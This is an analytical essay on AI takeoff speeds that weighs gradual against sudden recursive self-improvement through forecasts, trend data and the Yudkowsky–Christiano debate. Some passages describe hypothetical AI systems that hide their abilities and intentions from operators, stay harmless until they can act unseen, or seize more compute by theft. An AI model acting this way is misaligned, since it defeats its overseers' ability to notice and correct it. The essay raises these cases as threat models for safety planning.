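The premise holds best when many people are working on a problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The jump is possible only because the company neglected something obvious for years. AI companies are unlikely to neglect easy ways to speed up their own research, so they should see few such jumps.

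Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden change, replies that the weak versions may have no noticeable effect. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but the same rate of growth transforms society when it goes from 66 to 200. Yudkowsky also points out that the weak versions could come five days before the strong ones as easily as five years. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny change in one number separates a fizzle from an explosion.

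Christiano answered in 2022 with testable predictions. He expected that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, which would be hard to overlook. He also expected a smooth handover, in which AI at first improves itself about as fast as people had been improving it just before.

The record so far supports Christiano's view of how long the weak stage lasts. OpenAI released Codex, a model that helps people write programs, in 2021. Five years later, one leading company is apparently improving its models twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI, but people still choose the research directions. So the interval between slightly useful and great AI has already lasted years, and the weak versions have had visible effects.

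That doesn't guarantee that the rest of the path is equally smooth. There could be a gap between AI that does most of the research and AI that does all of it. Astral Codex Ten argues that this is unlikely. Its reasoning is that in many laboratories interns do much of the work while a professor solves the hardest problems, so some levels of ability must be enough for two thirds of research but not all of it. This is reasonable, though AI's abilities are distributed differently from an intern's. Christiano himself put the probability of a fast takeoff at about a third.

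### Speeding up one part leaves the rest

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days and that AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other 10 days remain, so the project is ten times as fast and cannot get any faster until something shortens those 10 days. Computer designers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI does and s is how many times faster AI does it.

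| Share AI does | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people still have to do half of the research, making an already fast AI another ten times faster hardly speeds up the research as a whole, so even an extremely fast AI programmer cannot cause an intelligence explosion by itself.

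Lambert argues from limits of this kind. He accepts that models now help to make their successors, but he expects so much loss in the process that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. One reason is that agents are good at improving a single score, while a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging other abilities.

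Another reason is that each extra agent adds less than the one before. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but few people can organise 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks every day. An AI manager could do the organising and think of the tasks, but Lambert expects that it too would soon gain less from each extra agent, because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. Prime Intellect's contest supports this, since its 18 models mostly found the same ideas.

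Lambert's forecast of nearly linear progress fits poorly with METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. But he had already predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step. He also warns that the start of every S-shaped curve looks exponential, so one doubling isn't enough to tell whether progress is exponential or in the early part of an S-shaped curve.

Money is a further limit. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* grants that AI will shorten the time needed for a given improvement, but notes that training a leading model would still take vast amounts of capital and compute even if AI did most of the development. Investors have so far funded losses in the hope of later profits. A better model does not remove this limit unless it also brings in more revenue or costs less to train.

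AI may remove these bottlenecks by learning to do the remaining work too. Tadepalli estimates how quickly this could happen using models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still did 10% of research, one doubling would reduce their share to 4% and another to 1.6%. The maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from 10 times to 25 times, and then to about 60 times. In the data he uses, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so two doublings would take less than nine months.

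That is probably too fast. The calculation assumes that length is what makes a task hard for AI, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had days left and failed because of bad judgement. Also, according to the estimate Tadepalli adopts, more than half of the growth in the horizon came from extra training compute.

Amdahl's law also assumes that nothing can make up for the missing 10%. In practice, a laboratory short of good judgement can partly compensate by trying more ideas. Tadepalli's formula for the limit on research output gives the same factor of ten if no substitution is possible. With his central value for substitution, it gives a factor of about 370, provided that AI labour is practically unlimited. Research may therefore speed up by much more than ten times despite the bottleneck.

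These answers count more against the claim that bottlenecks will keep progress slow than against the claim that it will be gradual. If the human share shrinks from 10% to 4% to 1.6%, research speeds up in stages. Astral Codex Ten argues that people will be spending a thousandth of an hour on each breakthrough before they spend none, so removing them altogether will make little difference.

### The argument about data

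Data is another input that may run short. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that a shortage could slow the cycle in which AI systems create their successors, and that this might be good.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) agrees about the slowdown but denies that it would stop progress from accelerating. It describes two serious problems. First, developers now improve their training data largely by drawing on human experts and human-written software. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Second, current models learned about today's methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs. When AI invents a replacement for the transformer, no such material will exist for the new method, so the AI may at first be worse at using its own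 invention than the old method.

Forethought replies that these handicaps apply about equally to every step. If three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, a handicap that adds 50% to each makes them take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each improvement still takes less time than the one before.

This is correct if the handicap stays the same. In the example, though, each step takes three quarters as long as the last, so a handicap that grew by a third at every step (from 1.5 times the normal length to 2, then 2.7) would cancel the acceleration. One of Forethought's reasons for expecting a steady handicap is that better learning methods would eventually let AI master new ideas from few examples. There is no data yet from AI systems beyond the human level to check this.

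Forethought also concedes that data could delay the automation of AI research. Models have plenty of code to learn from but far fewer examples of good research taste, and the skills they acquire through reinforcement learning still carry over only partly to other tasks. A developer might have to build practice tasks for most parts of the research process. Automation would then advance one part at a time, much as proponents of gradual change expect.

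### Easy ideas run out

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish are near the surface and easily fooled. Later catches take hours, then days, because the remaining fish are deeper and warier.

Tadepalli's examples come from several fields. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. AI research has used up easy ideas too. He mentions removing duplicate text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Both brought large one-time gains.

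However, effort may grow faster than difficulty. If a field's problems become twice as hard each year but its workforce grows 2.3-fold, as OpenAI's staff recently did, the field makes about 15% more progress each year than the year before. Human workforces can't keep growing like that for long, but the number of AI systems doing research could. Estimates of the returns ratio for software are too close to 1 to show whether effort would grow faster than difficulty.

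Historical averages can also mislead. Lambert quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that science slows down as it becomes more complex. The quoted passage also cites a study that found patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900. But aircraft, antibiotics and computers all came in the century after that peak, so enormous change is possible even while the rate of invention per person falls.

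Diminishing returns are also the premise that least supports gradual change. They slow progress by making each further gain harder to achieve, but a single idea worth many years of ordinary progress could still cause a jump. In Thorstad's comparison, that would be like finding a second pond. The argument holds only if such ideas are rare, or take so long to exploit that their benefits arrive in stages. The history of optimisers fits this, since the best new ones were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The transformer fits less well because its advantage was much greater at large scale.

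### Hanson's economy and Drexler's tools

The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that the change would be gradual. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries. Gears made steam engines possible, and steam engines made railways possible, but industrialisation did not happen at any single moment.

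Hanson imagined an investor considering a company called UberTool, whose tools are very good at improving one another. The company plans to develop them in private until they are worth a fortune. Groups of technologies have often improved one another, but Hanson thought that only about three such episodes had changed the growth rate of the world economy. An investor should therefore doubt that one company's private tools would improve faster than everyone else's.

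Hanson expected the first powerful AI to consist of uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. AI development is also less widely spread than he supposed. Lambert sees two or perhaps three laboratories pulling ahead with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. That makes it easier for one organisation to get far in front, even if its own progress is smooth.

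Eric Drexler, who writes about the future of technology, has a version of the argument that depends less on who owns the tools. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, published on AI Prospects, he argues that recursive improvement has already begun, across the whole research system rather than in one program that rewrites itself. His opening example is automatic differentiation. Researchers once had to work out the gradient by hand for each kind of model, which was slow and led to mistakes. Software such as Theano automated that work, which let many more people try new kinds of network. Thousands of specialised tools now remove obstacles in the same way, and some of them came out of the research they speed up.

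Drexler adds that relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while removing all of them would bring a revolution. He therefore expects gradual progress towards a large change, and he regards the full automation of research as a matter of time.

Progress could speed up sharply near the end of that route. Suppose that research consists of ten equal tasks, done one after another, and that AI takes them over one at a time, doing each 100 times as fast as people. Automating the first five makes research only about twice as fast. Automating nine makes it about nine times as fast, and automating the tenth makes it 100 times as fast. Capability would still pass through every intermediate level, but the last step alone would make progress about 11 times as fast.

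Whether this happens depends on whether the last human tasks are automated one at a time or all at once. If they all require the same ability, such as knowing which results to trust, a single advance could automate them together. Many of the failures of today's research agents came from poor judgement, which gives some reason to worry about this. But judgement also improves gradually, and the stronger models in Prime Intellect's contest were already more careful experimenters than the weaker ones.

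### Gradual change can be fast

Davidson's forecast allows for bottlenecks and diminishing returns, but it still has AI going from 20% to 100% of human jobs in about three years. His 80% range is wide, from about ten months to 12.5 years.

Astral Codex Ten reproduces a calculation that explains the speed. Suppose that 20,000 good researchers now double the quality of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 years of work. Ideas get harder to find, so assume that by the time AI matches people, a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million years. Training such an AI takes so much compute that a tenth of it could then run 100 million copies, each as productive as a person. If the work could be divided perfectly, the next doubling would take them about two weeks, though Davidson allows about a month.

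Research work can't be divided perfectly, and some of it has to wait for training runs and new chips. Davidson's full model includes a term for these limits, with a value taken from similar cases in economics. Astral Codex Ten found that removing the explosion from the model usually required assumptions about bottlenecks or teamwork that seemed too pessimistic for a normal economy. But no economy has ever gained 100 million researchers at once, so the normal values may not apply.

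Many of the inputs are educated guesses, and at least one was soon out of date. In January 2023, Davidson assumed that investors would not fully recognise the importance of AI until around 2034. The exact figure of three years therefore deserves little weight. The calculation still shows that someone can accept all four premises and expect most of the change to happen within a single government's term.

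### What gradual change gives safety work

In a sudden takeoff, people would have to solve every important safety problem in advance, without practice on anything similar. A gradual takeoff would give them warnings, which could persuade governments and companies to act. They could also test safety methods on systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and fix the ones that fail.

A gradual takeoff has disadvantages too. Astral Codex Ten notes that it would leave the outcome to competition among many companies and governments, with nobody in overall control. Plans would also go out of date, because partly transformative systems would keep changing the circumstances.

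How useful the warnings are depends first on how quickly new generations of AI arrive. If a careful trial takes a year and a new generation arrives every six months, the results describe a system two generations old. At one generation every two months, that system is six generations old. Tests on weaker systems are informative only if stronger ones behave similarly, which becomes less certain with each generation in between.

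People also have to recognise a warning when they get one. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all of it. If the change is gradual, the warnings should come during that period. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The change was gradual and experts were watching for it, yet they couldn't agree on whether the models had crossed the threshold.

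Secrecy makes this harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Outsiders can read the conclusion but can't work through the reasons for it. An AI system might also hide what it can do. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a system whose IQ doubles every six months has reached 200 and needs 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to appear harmless for a year. Its ability would rise smoothly during that year, but people would see no sign of the rise until a sudden change at the end.

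Competition gives companies a reason to keep secrets, as with Anthropic's redactions, and to hurry. Rivals could overtake a company that stops for a year to study a warning, so it may instead use the time that gradual change provides to build the next model.

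## The arguments for a sudden jump

People who expect a sudden jump can accept that AI improves in small steps. They argue that one step could have a far larger effect than those before it, or that outsiders would see nothing until many steps had accumulated.

### Criticality

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. A 0.2% difference in k can determine whether the chain reaction dies out or grows. Suppose a pile of uranium starts with 1,000 neutrons. If k is 0.999, fewer than 400 remain after 1,000 generations and practically none after 10,000. If k is 1.001, there are about 2,700 after 1,000 generations and 22 million after 10,000.

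Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes how Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago first took k past 1, in December 1942. The team had stacked uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court and was pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. After each earlier pull, the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, of twelve inches, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. That was enough time for 14 doublings, or about 16,000-fold growth, with k at only 1.0006.

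In the analogy, improvements to an AI system take the place of neutrons. If each improvement leads to less than one further improvement, the gains die out, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". If each leads to more than one, they keep multiplying.

The reaction in the pile grew slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did. That would have required an overall k only about 0.6% higher. For an AI system, the late neutrons correspond to slow improvements such as new chip factories, and the prompt ones to changes the system can make at once, such as rewriting its software or buying or stealing access to more computers. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if such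 fast changes are enough to sustain its growth. He thinks this is possible partly because an AI could use its gains to improve its own design, whereas people have made all their discoveries without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

The usual reply is that passing 1 does not itself cause a leap. If each improvement leads to 1.05 more, the number of improvements per round doubles after about 14 rounds. That takes nearly five years if a round lasts four months, and two weeks if it lasts a day. The speed depends on how long a round lasts, and the loops that have improved whole AI models so far take months. Agents can rewrite their own tools much faster, but nobody has shown that such changes sustain themselves. In the eight-day AIDE² run, for example, the resulting agent was not clearly better at making improvements than the one it was meant to replace.

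In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, Christiano also replies that if some system could explode in a day, an earlier one could have exploded in a month, and would have done so first. He therefore expects a smooth handover, with AI overtaking human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. Yudkowsky doubts that comparing their speeds means much, and asks when in prehistory human intelligence was exactly as fast as evolution.

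Christiano's reply is convincing if developers move through the intermediate speeds one at a time. The pile also had intermediate speeds, but they all lay within a range of about 0.6% in k, so anyone who changed k in bigger steps would have skipped them. Nobody knows how wide the corresponding range is for AI.

Fermi could move in small enough steps because he had a theory. He had calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. When Yudkowsky used the same story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), a commenter objected that Fermi had a powerful model that predicted the change, while Yudkowsky offered only a general warning that such changes happen. Yudkowsky conceded in the post that self-improvement has no fixed k, because a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. In the 2013 paper, he says he is not arguing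 by analogy. The pile does show that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but not whether AI research is close to such a point. The nearest thing to a measured k is the returns ratio, and estimates of it fall on both sides of 1.

### The last human step

Suppose each round of improvement takes eleven days. A machine needs one day to make and test a change, and people need ten days to check the results, approve them and choose what to try next. Making the machine ten times as fast would shorten the round only to 10.1 days. If AI could do the people's part just as well in negligible time, handing that work to AI would shorten the round to one day and raise the number of rounds a year from 33 to 365. If every round improved the system by 1%, after a year it would be nearly 38 times as good as at the start, instead of 1.39 times. Once AI was able to do the people's part, the jump would require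 no further invention, only the company's decision to stop waiting for people.

The effect could be larger if AI took over every job in a laboratory. Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* estimates that a laboratory that could replace all its employees with AI could multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and that these AI workers could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Research would speed up by less than the workforce grew, though. If each doubling of the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, the gain is about 316-fold, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could lower it further.

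The reply is that the human share of the work shrinks gradually. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a scenario in which AI does 2% of the work, then 5%, then 50% and eventually all of it. If the ten human days halve repeatedly while the machine time stays at one day, the round shortens from 11 days to 6, then 3.5, then 2.25. No halving makes the round even twice as fast. Once people take only half a day, removing them altogether makes it 1.5 times as fast. Christiano likewise expects people to be making only a modest contribution by the time they leave the process. Yudkowsky answers that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how people dropped out of top-level Go.

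Recent experience mostly supports a gradual change. Anthropic's model writes most of the company's code while people still choose the research directions, so automation has clearly come in parts. But the share of code the model writes does not measure how long each round of improvement still has to wait for a person.

The reply also fails if a rule keeps people in the loop after AI could do their part. Suppose the machine's part takes 30 days at first and a regulation requires ten days of human approval. Repealing the regulation at that point would make the loop a third faster, but repealing it after the machine's part has fallen to one day would make the loop eleven times as fast. Christiano accepts this case. He thinks a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast and sudden one, is very likely if, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, people refuse or are unable to use it to speed up AI research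 and then one day become willing.

Some proposals for regulating self-improvement require approval of every major change, which could produce this situation. That isn't a good reason to reject the requirement, because the delay is partly intended and people may catch serious mistakes. But a government that adopts such a rule should make it hard to repeal suddenly, and should relax it only in stages, if at all.

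### One very large search

Participants in an online forum discussed another way AI might appear to arrive suddenly. In their scenario, a company spends a billion dollars on a single architecture search, using a slightly unfamiliar family of designs. The search finds a design that becomes generally intelligent once the company trains it. The search may have passed through many designs that came close, but the program discarded each one after scoring it, and nobody used any of them. To people outside the company, AI seems to go from limited to general in one project.

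The scenario's defender gave two reasons why earlier searches might have found nothing similar. Perhaps nobody had run a search on the scale of the billion-dollar one. Or that search might have taken a different path, since searches that start from different random choices can explore very different designs.

A critic asked why any company would go from a million-dollar search to a billion-dollar one without trying ten million first. Developers who work by trial and error have no reason to expect success at one budget but not at the next one down. A larger search may also improve the best design only slightly. If the quality of designs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 100 random designs has an average quality of 0.990, and the best of 1,000 has 0.999. And if one design in ten billion is generally intelligent and one in a billion is nearly so, a random search would find a nearly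 general design first about ten times out of eleven.

Real searches build on partial successes instead of picking designs at random, which makes the scenario unlikely. If near misses work fairly well, a smaller search should find some of them, and somebody would probably put them to use. If they don't work at all, a search that improves its designs bit by bit has nothing to guide it and can succeed only by luck. The warning could still be short, because a hundred-million-dollar search might find a near miss only a few months before the larger search finds the successful design.

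Evolution is the best precedent for a search that produces a surprising result. It too built on partial successes, yet a fairly small genetic change separates chimpanzees from humans, who can build nuclear plants. Astral Codex Ten points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the conclusion that believers in a hard takeoff draw from this, which is that general intelligence might be "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

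Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or design technology. An easy improvement could therefore go unused for millions of years, whereas a company looking for useful AI would be much less likely to leave it unused. Yudkowsky agrees that developers' aims matter, but thinks human evolution still shows that small changes in design can produce very broad abilities. He is right that such designs exist, but a single case, from a process with different aims, is weak evidence that developers would reach one before finding less general systems that are still worth selling.

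### Unused capacity

A better algorithm can take effect on all the existing hardware at once. If a developer discovers how to get the same results with a tenth of the computation, its data centres can do ten times as much useful work without new chips. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky imagines a team that gets a generally intelligent system working and then gives it 100 times as many chips, expanding it faster than evolution could enlarge a brain.

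Some ideas might bring large, sudden gains because they make a whole range of problems easier. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* calls such an idea an insight and gives Newton's calculus as an example. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to make sudden gains this way once they can do AI theory themselves. He also notes that insights don't repeat, because nobody can make calculus twice as powerful by doing again what Newton did to discover it. An insight could therefore cause one large jump without starting a series of them.

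How likely this is depends on how large algorithmic steps usually are. If efficiency normally doubles every nine months, a tenfold gain represents two and a half years of progress, and the 1.4-fold gain of the best optimisers over AdamW represents between four and five months. At that rate, an algorithm that delivered ten years of progress would have to be about 10,000 times as efficient as the one it replaced. If efficiency normally improves faster, a gain of any given size represents less time.

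The transformer is probably the most important algorithmic step in recent AI. Christiano says it helped significantly but was "not a huge jump" compared with the gains from making models larger. He admits that he has only one good graph in mind, so his claim is more an informed recollection than a measurement. Yudkowsky replies that a decisive algorithm might show little advantage on the tasks people already measure but scale much faster on tasks that few people care about yet. The transformer's history partly supports this, because its advantage grew with scale.

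Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which combined mostly familiar techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano attributes the jump to investment, because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. He estimates that it amounted to only a few years of progress, and he doesn't expect such easy gains in a field where companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

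However, total spending may be a poor guide. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with all research on transport, and Yudkowsky thinks major advances often come from areas with little investment. A large industry can neglect a particular idea. The hardware argument is therefore valid, but it assumes an unusually large algorithmic step, and there are few good measurements of how often those occur.

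### Gradual inside, sudden outside

Suppose a company's best model doubles in capability every four months, but the company releases a model only once a year. Its researchers see steady doublings, while the public sees nothing for a year and then an eightfold jump. If the company waits two years, the jump is 64-fold. Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to rise smoothly, but the size of the visible steps to depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release models.

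Yudkowsky and Christiano's argument about OpenAI's programming model Codex shows how much the impression of a sudden jump depends on point of view. Yudkowsky says that Codex "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. Christiano disputes this, but he says he is comparing Codex with the coding assistants people could already use, not with earlier prototypes inside OpenAI, so the two descriptions could both be accurate.

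Regulation can also hide progress. Yudkowsky notes that scientists can design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it, so designing it in an hour would barely affect the economy. He expects the same AI that could end the world to be able to drive a car, but thinks regulators might approve the car too late for it to matter. Economic output could therefore stay on trend while the technology behind it changed completely.

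An AI system's own incentives could also turn a smooth rise in ability into a sudden change in behaviour. Yudkowsky describes a system that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators, and so takes no action if it does not want to be caught. A slightly better system that can hide everything may act immediately. Operators would see good behaviour from both systems until the second one acted, so they could learn little from a record of safe behaviour about how close the change was.

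This matters even if the technology improves gradually. Governments, rival companies and outside safety researchers can respond only to what they see. If capabilities rise smoothly inside one laboratory, only that laboratory sees the warning signs unless it shares them. Regular disclosure of internal test results would give outsiders the same view as the company. Disclosure would not help if a system deceived its developers too, so tests that a model cannot easily recognise or manipulate are also necessary.

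### What each side predicts

Yudkowsky points out that almost any jump looks foreshadowed afterwards. There was an almost critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but only an hour before. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew at a fifth of its speed. Whatever happens with AI, somebody will be able to find in the records an earlier system with most of the same ingredients. The claim that weaker versions come first is therefore too easy to satisfy unless its supporters specify in advance how much earlier the weaker version will come and how large its effect will be.

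Christiano similarly objects that if Yudkowsky's theory allows AI to stagnate, progress smoothly or leap, a leap should not count as a successful prediction. He repeatedly asks Yudkowsky for something they could bet on, and their answers show where the two disagree.

| Observation | Christiano expects | Yudkowsky expects |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Very likely a year of 10% growth before any catastrophe | Growth near its usual rate until the end, though 10% is possible |
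| Speed of AI research when AI takes over from people | About the same as just before, then faster | Possibly far faster, with no comparable stage in between |
| Earlier systems | Able to do nearly the same things, years before | Built from similar parts, but with a small fraction of the effect |
| Investment in the decisive technology | Trillions of dollars across the industry | Possibly a billion dollars on an approach that others neglected |
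| Income from Codex and similar tools | Under $10 million a year at first, then doubling yearly | No firm forecast: five years of stagnation or a leap within two would not surprise him |

They agree about much of what happens before the decisive system. Both expect AI to become useful in many fields, and neither would be surprised by better coding assistants, so seeing either would do little to settle the argument. They consider betting on whether income from Codex would grow smoothly or in jumps, but leave the terms open. Yudkowsky worries that competition could keep earnings low even if the tools became much more valuable. A bet on 10% growth has a different problem, because Yudkowsky could win it only after the catastrophe had arrived.

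Smooth progress is still some evidence for the gradual view, even though Yudkowsky's view permits it. Suppose that steady growth in some measure has a probability of 80% under the gradual view and 40% under the sudden view. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should put the gradual view at about 67% after seeing steady growth. If the measure jumped instead, the same person should put the sudden view at 75%. But an observation favours one view only if its probability differs between the two. If both views imply an 80% chance that AI will go on improving smoothly until it can take over its own development, many years of smooth improvement before that point should not change anyone's mind.

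## Measurements that could tell gradual change from a jump

AI progress can rise above its past trend through a jump or an acceleration. In a jump, a single step lands far above the trend, and progress may then return to its old pace. In an acceleration, the trend becomes steeper without any unusually large step, and this still counts as gradual change, however fast it is.

People can easily confuse gradual change with a jump if they measure rarely. Suppose a capability score has been rising by 14 points a year. The table shows the points gained if progress stays steady, if the score jumps by a year's worth of progress in the sixth month, and if the pace doubles at the start.

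| Months | Steady progress | Jump in month 6 | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| 12 | 14 | 28 | 28 |
| 18 | 21 | 35 | 42 |
| 24 | 28 | 42 | 56 |

The jump and the acceleration produce the same score at 12 months, so anyone who measures once a year needs a second year to distinguish them. Half-yearly readings are better, because the jump produces one gain of 21 points followed by gains of 7, while the acceleration produces a gain of 14 every half-year.

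### How large a step counts as a jump

When AI Impacts studied the history of technology, it measured each step in years of earlier progress:

size in years = (new level − level the old trend predicts for that date) / yearly rise of the old trend

Its cut-off for a discontinuity was a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The first nuclear weapons are among the clearest cases, because they released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT after centuries in which explosives had improved slowly.

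The same calculation works for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had found in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain equalled 5/14 of a year's progress, or a little over four months. Part of that gain was expected from the trend. If the old record had stood for two months, for instance, the trend would have accounted for 2.3 of the five points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within about a week.

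To pass AI Impacts' cut-off, a model would have had to beat the trend by 140 points. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective compute (the amount of computation, adjusted for better algorithms) grows tenfold a year, so ten years of progress would mean a ten-billion-fold increase. A cut-off that suits explosives is therefore much too high for AI. A step worth two years of progress would fall below it, yet would leave governments and safety researchers badly unprepared. Reporting the size of each step in years is more useful than asking whether it passes the cut-off.

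### Capability trends

The Epoch index relies on a model of how test scores depend on capability. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Fitting all the values at once lets us compare two models that were never evaluated on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

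The formula also implies that scores rise slowly once a benchmark is nearly solved. If a is 0.1, raising a model's capability from the benchmark's difficulty to 10 points above it lifts the score from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 30 points above to 40 lifts the score only from 95% to 98%. Once models have nearly solved most benchmarks, the index depends on the few hard ones, and if a new model happens to do well on those, its gain can look like a jump.

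A single model above the trend is also weak evidence because a larger training run can produce one outlier. It takes several models in a row to establish a steeper trend. On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line through the company's earlier models, which put it around five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only 1.0 point above that line.

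A general index can also miss improvement in the abilities that matter most for self-improvement. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses a model that Anthropic keeps for internal use. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress, but it scored far above Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out general skills the model did not need. If so, an index of public, general-purpose models could stay on trend while research ability inside a company rose much faster.

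A trend for the whole field can steepen when no developer speeds up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd shows this with the leading companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026 when he wrote. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. The trend in the best capability achieved so far can also steepen when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

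The other widely used trend is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by the average time people take when they succeed at it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in the update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

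A doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year. METR's older estimate, a doubling every seven months, meant a little over threefold, so the doubling time has almost halved. This acceleration need not be a sign of self-improvement. *METR Time Horizons* connects it to reinforcement learning, which had been taking up a growing share of developers' compute. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share was large. The November update showed no slowdown. If the pace drops in 2027, the acceleration will look like a one-off gain from a new training method. If it doesn't, explanations involving AI's own contribution will become more plausible.

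ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much these numbers depend on the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and an error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Detecting an acceleration depends on the slope, which would not change if every horizon were multiplied by 2.3. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, the times for those tasks would be too short and the growth in horizons would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

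The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures of capability, but these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, though there was too little early data to rule one out.

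METR has started to include work that needs more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR now rates the evaluations by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But three or four verbal grades can't show whether the rate of progress is changing, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

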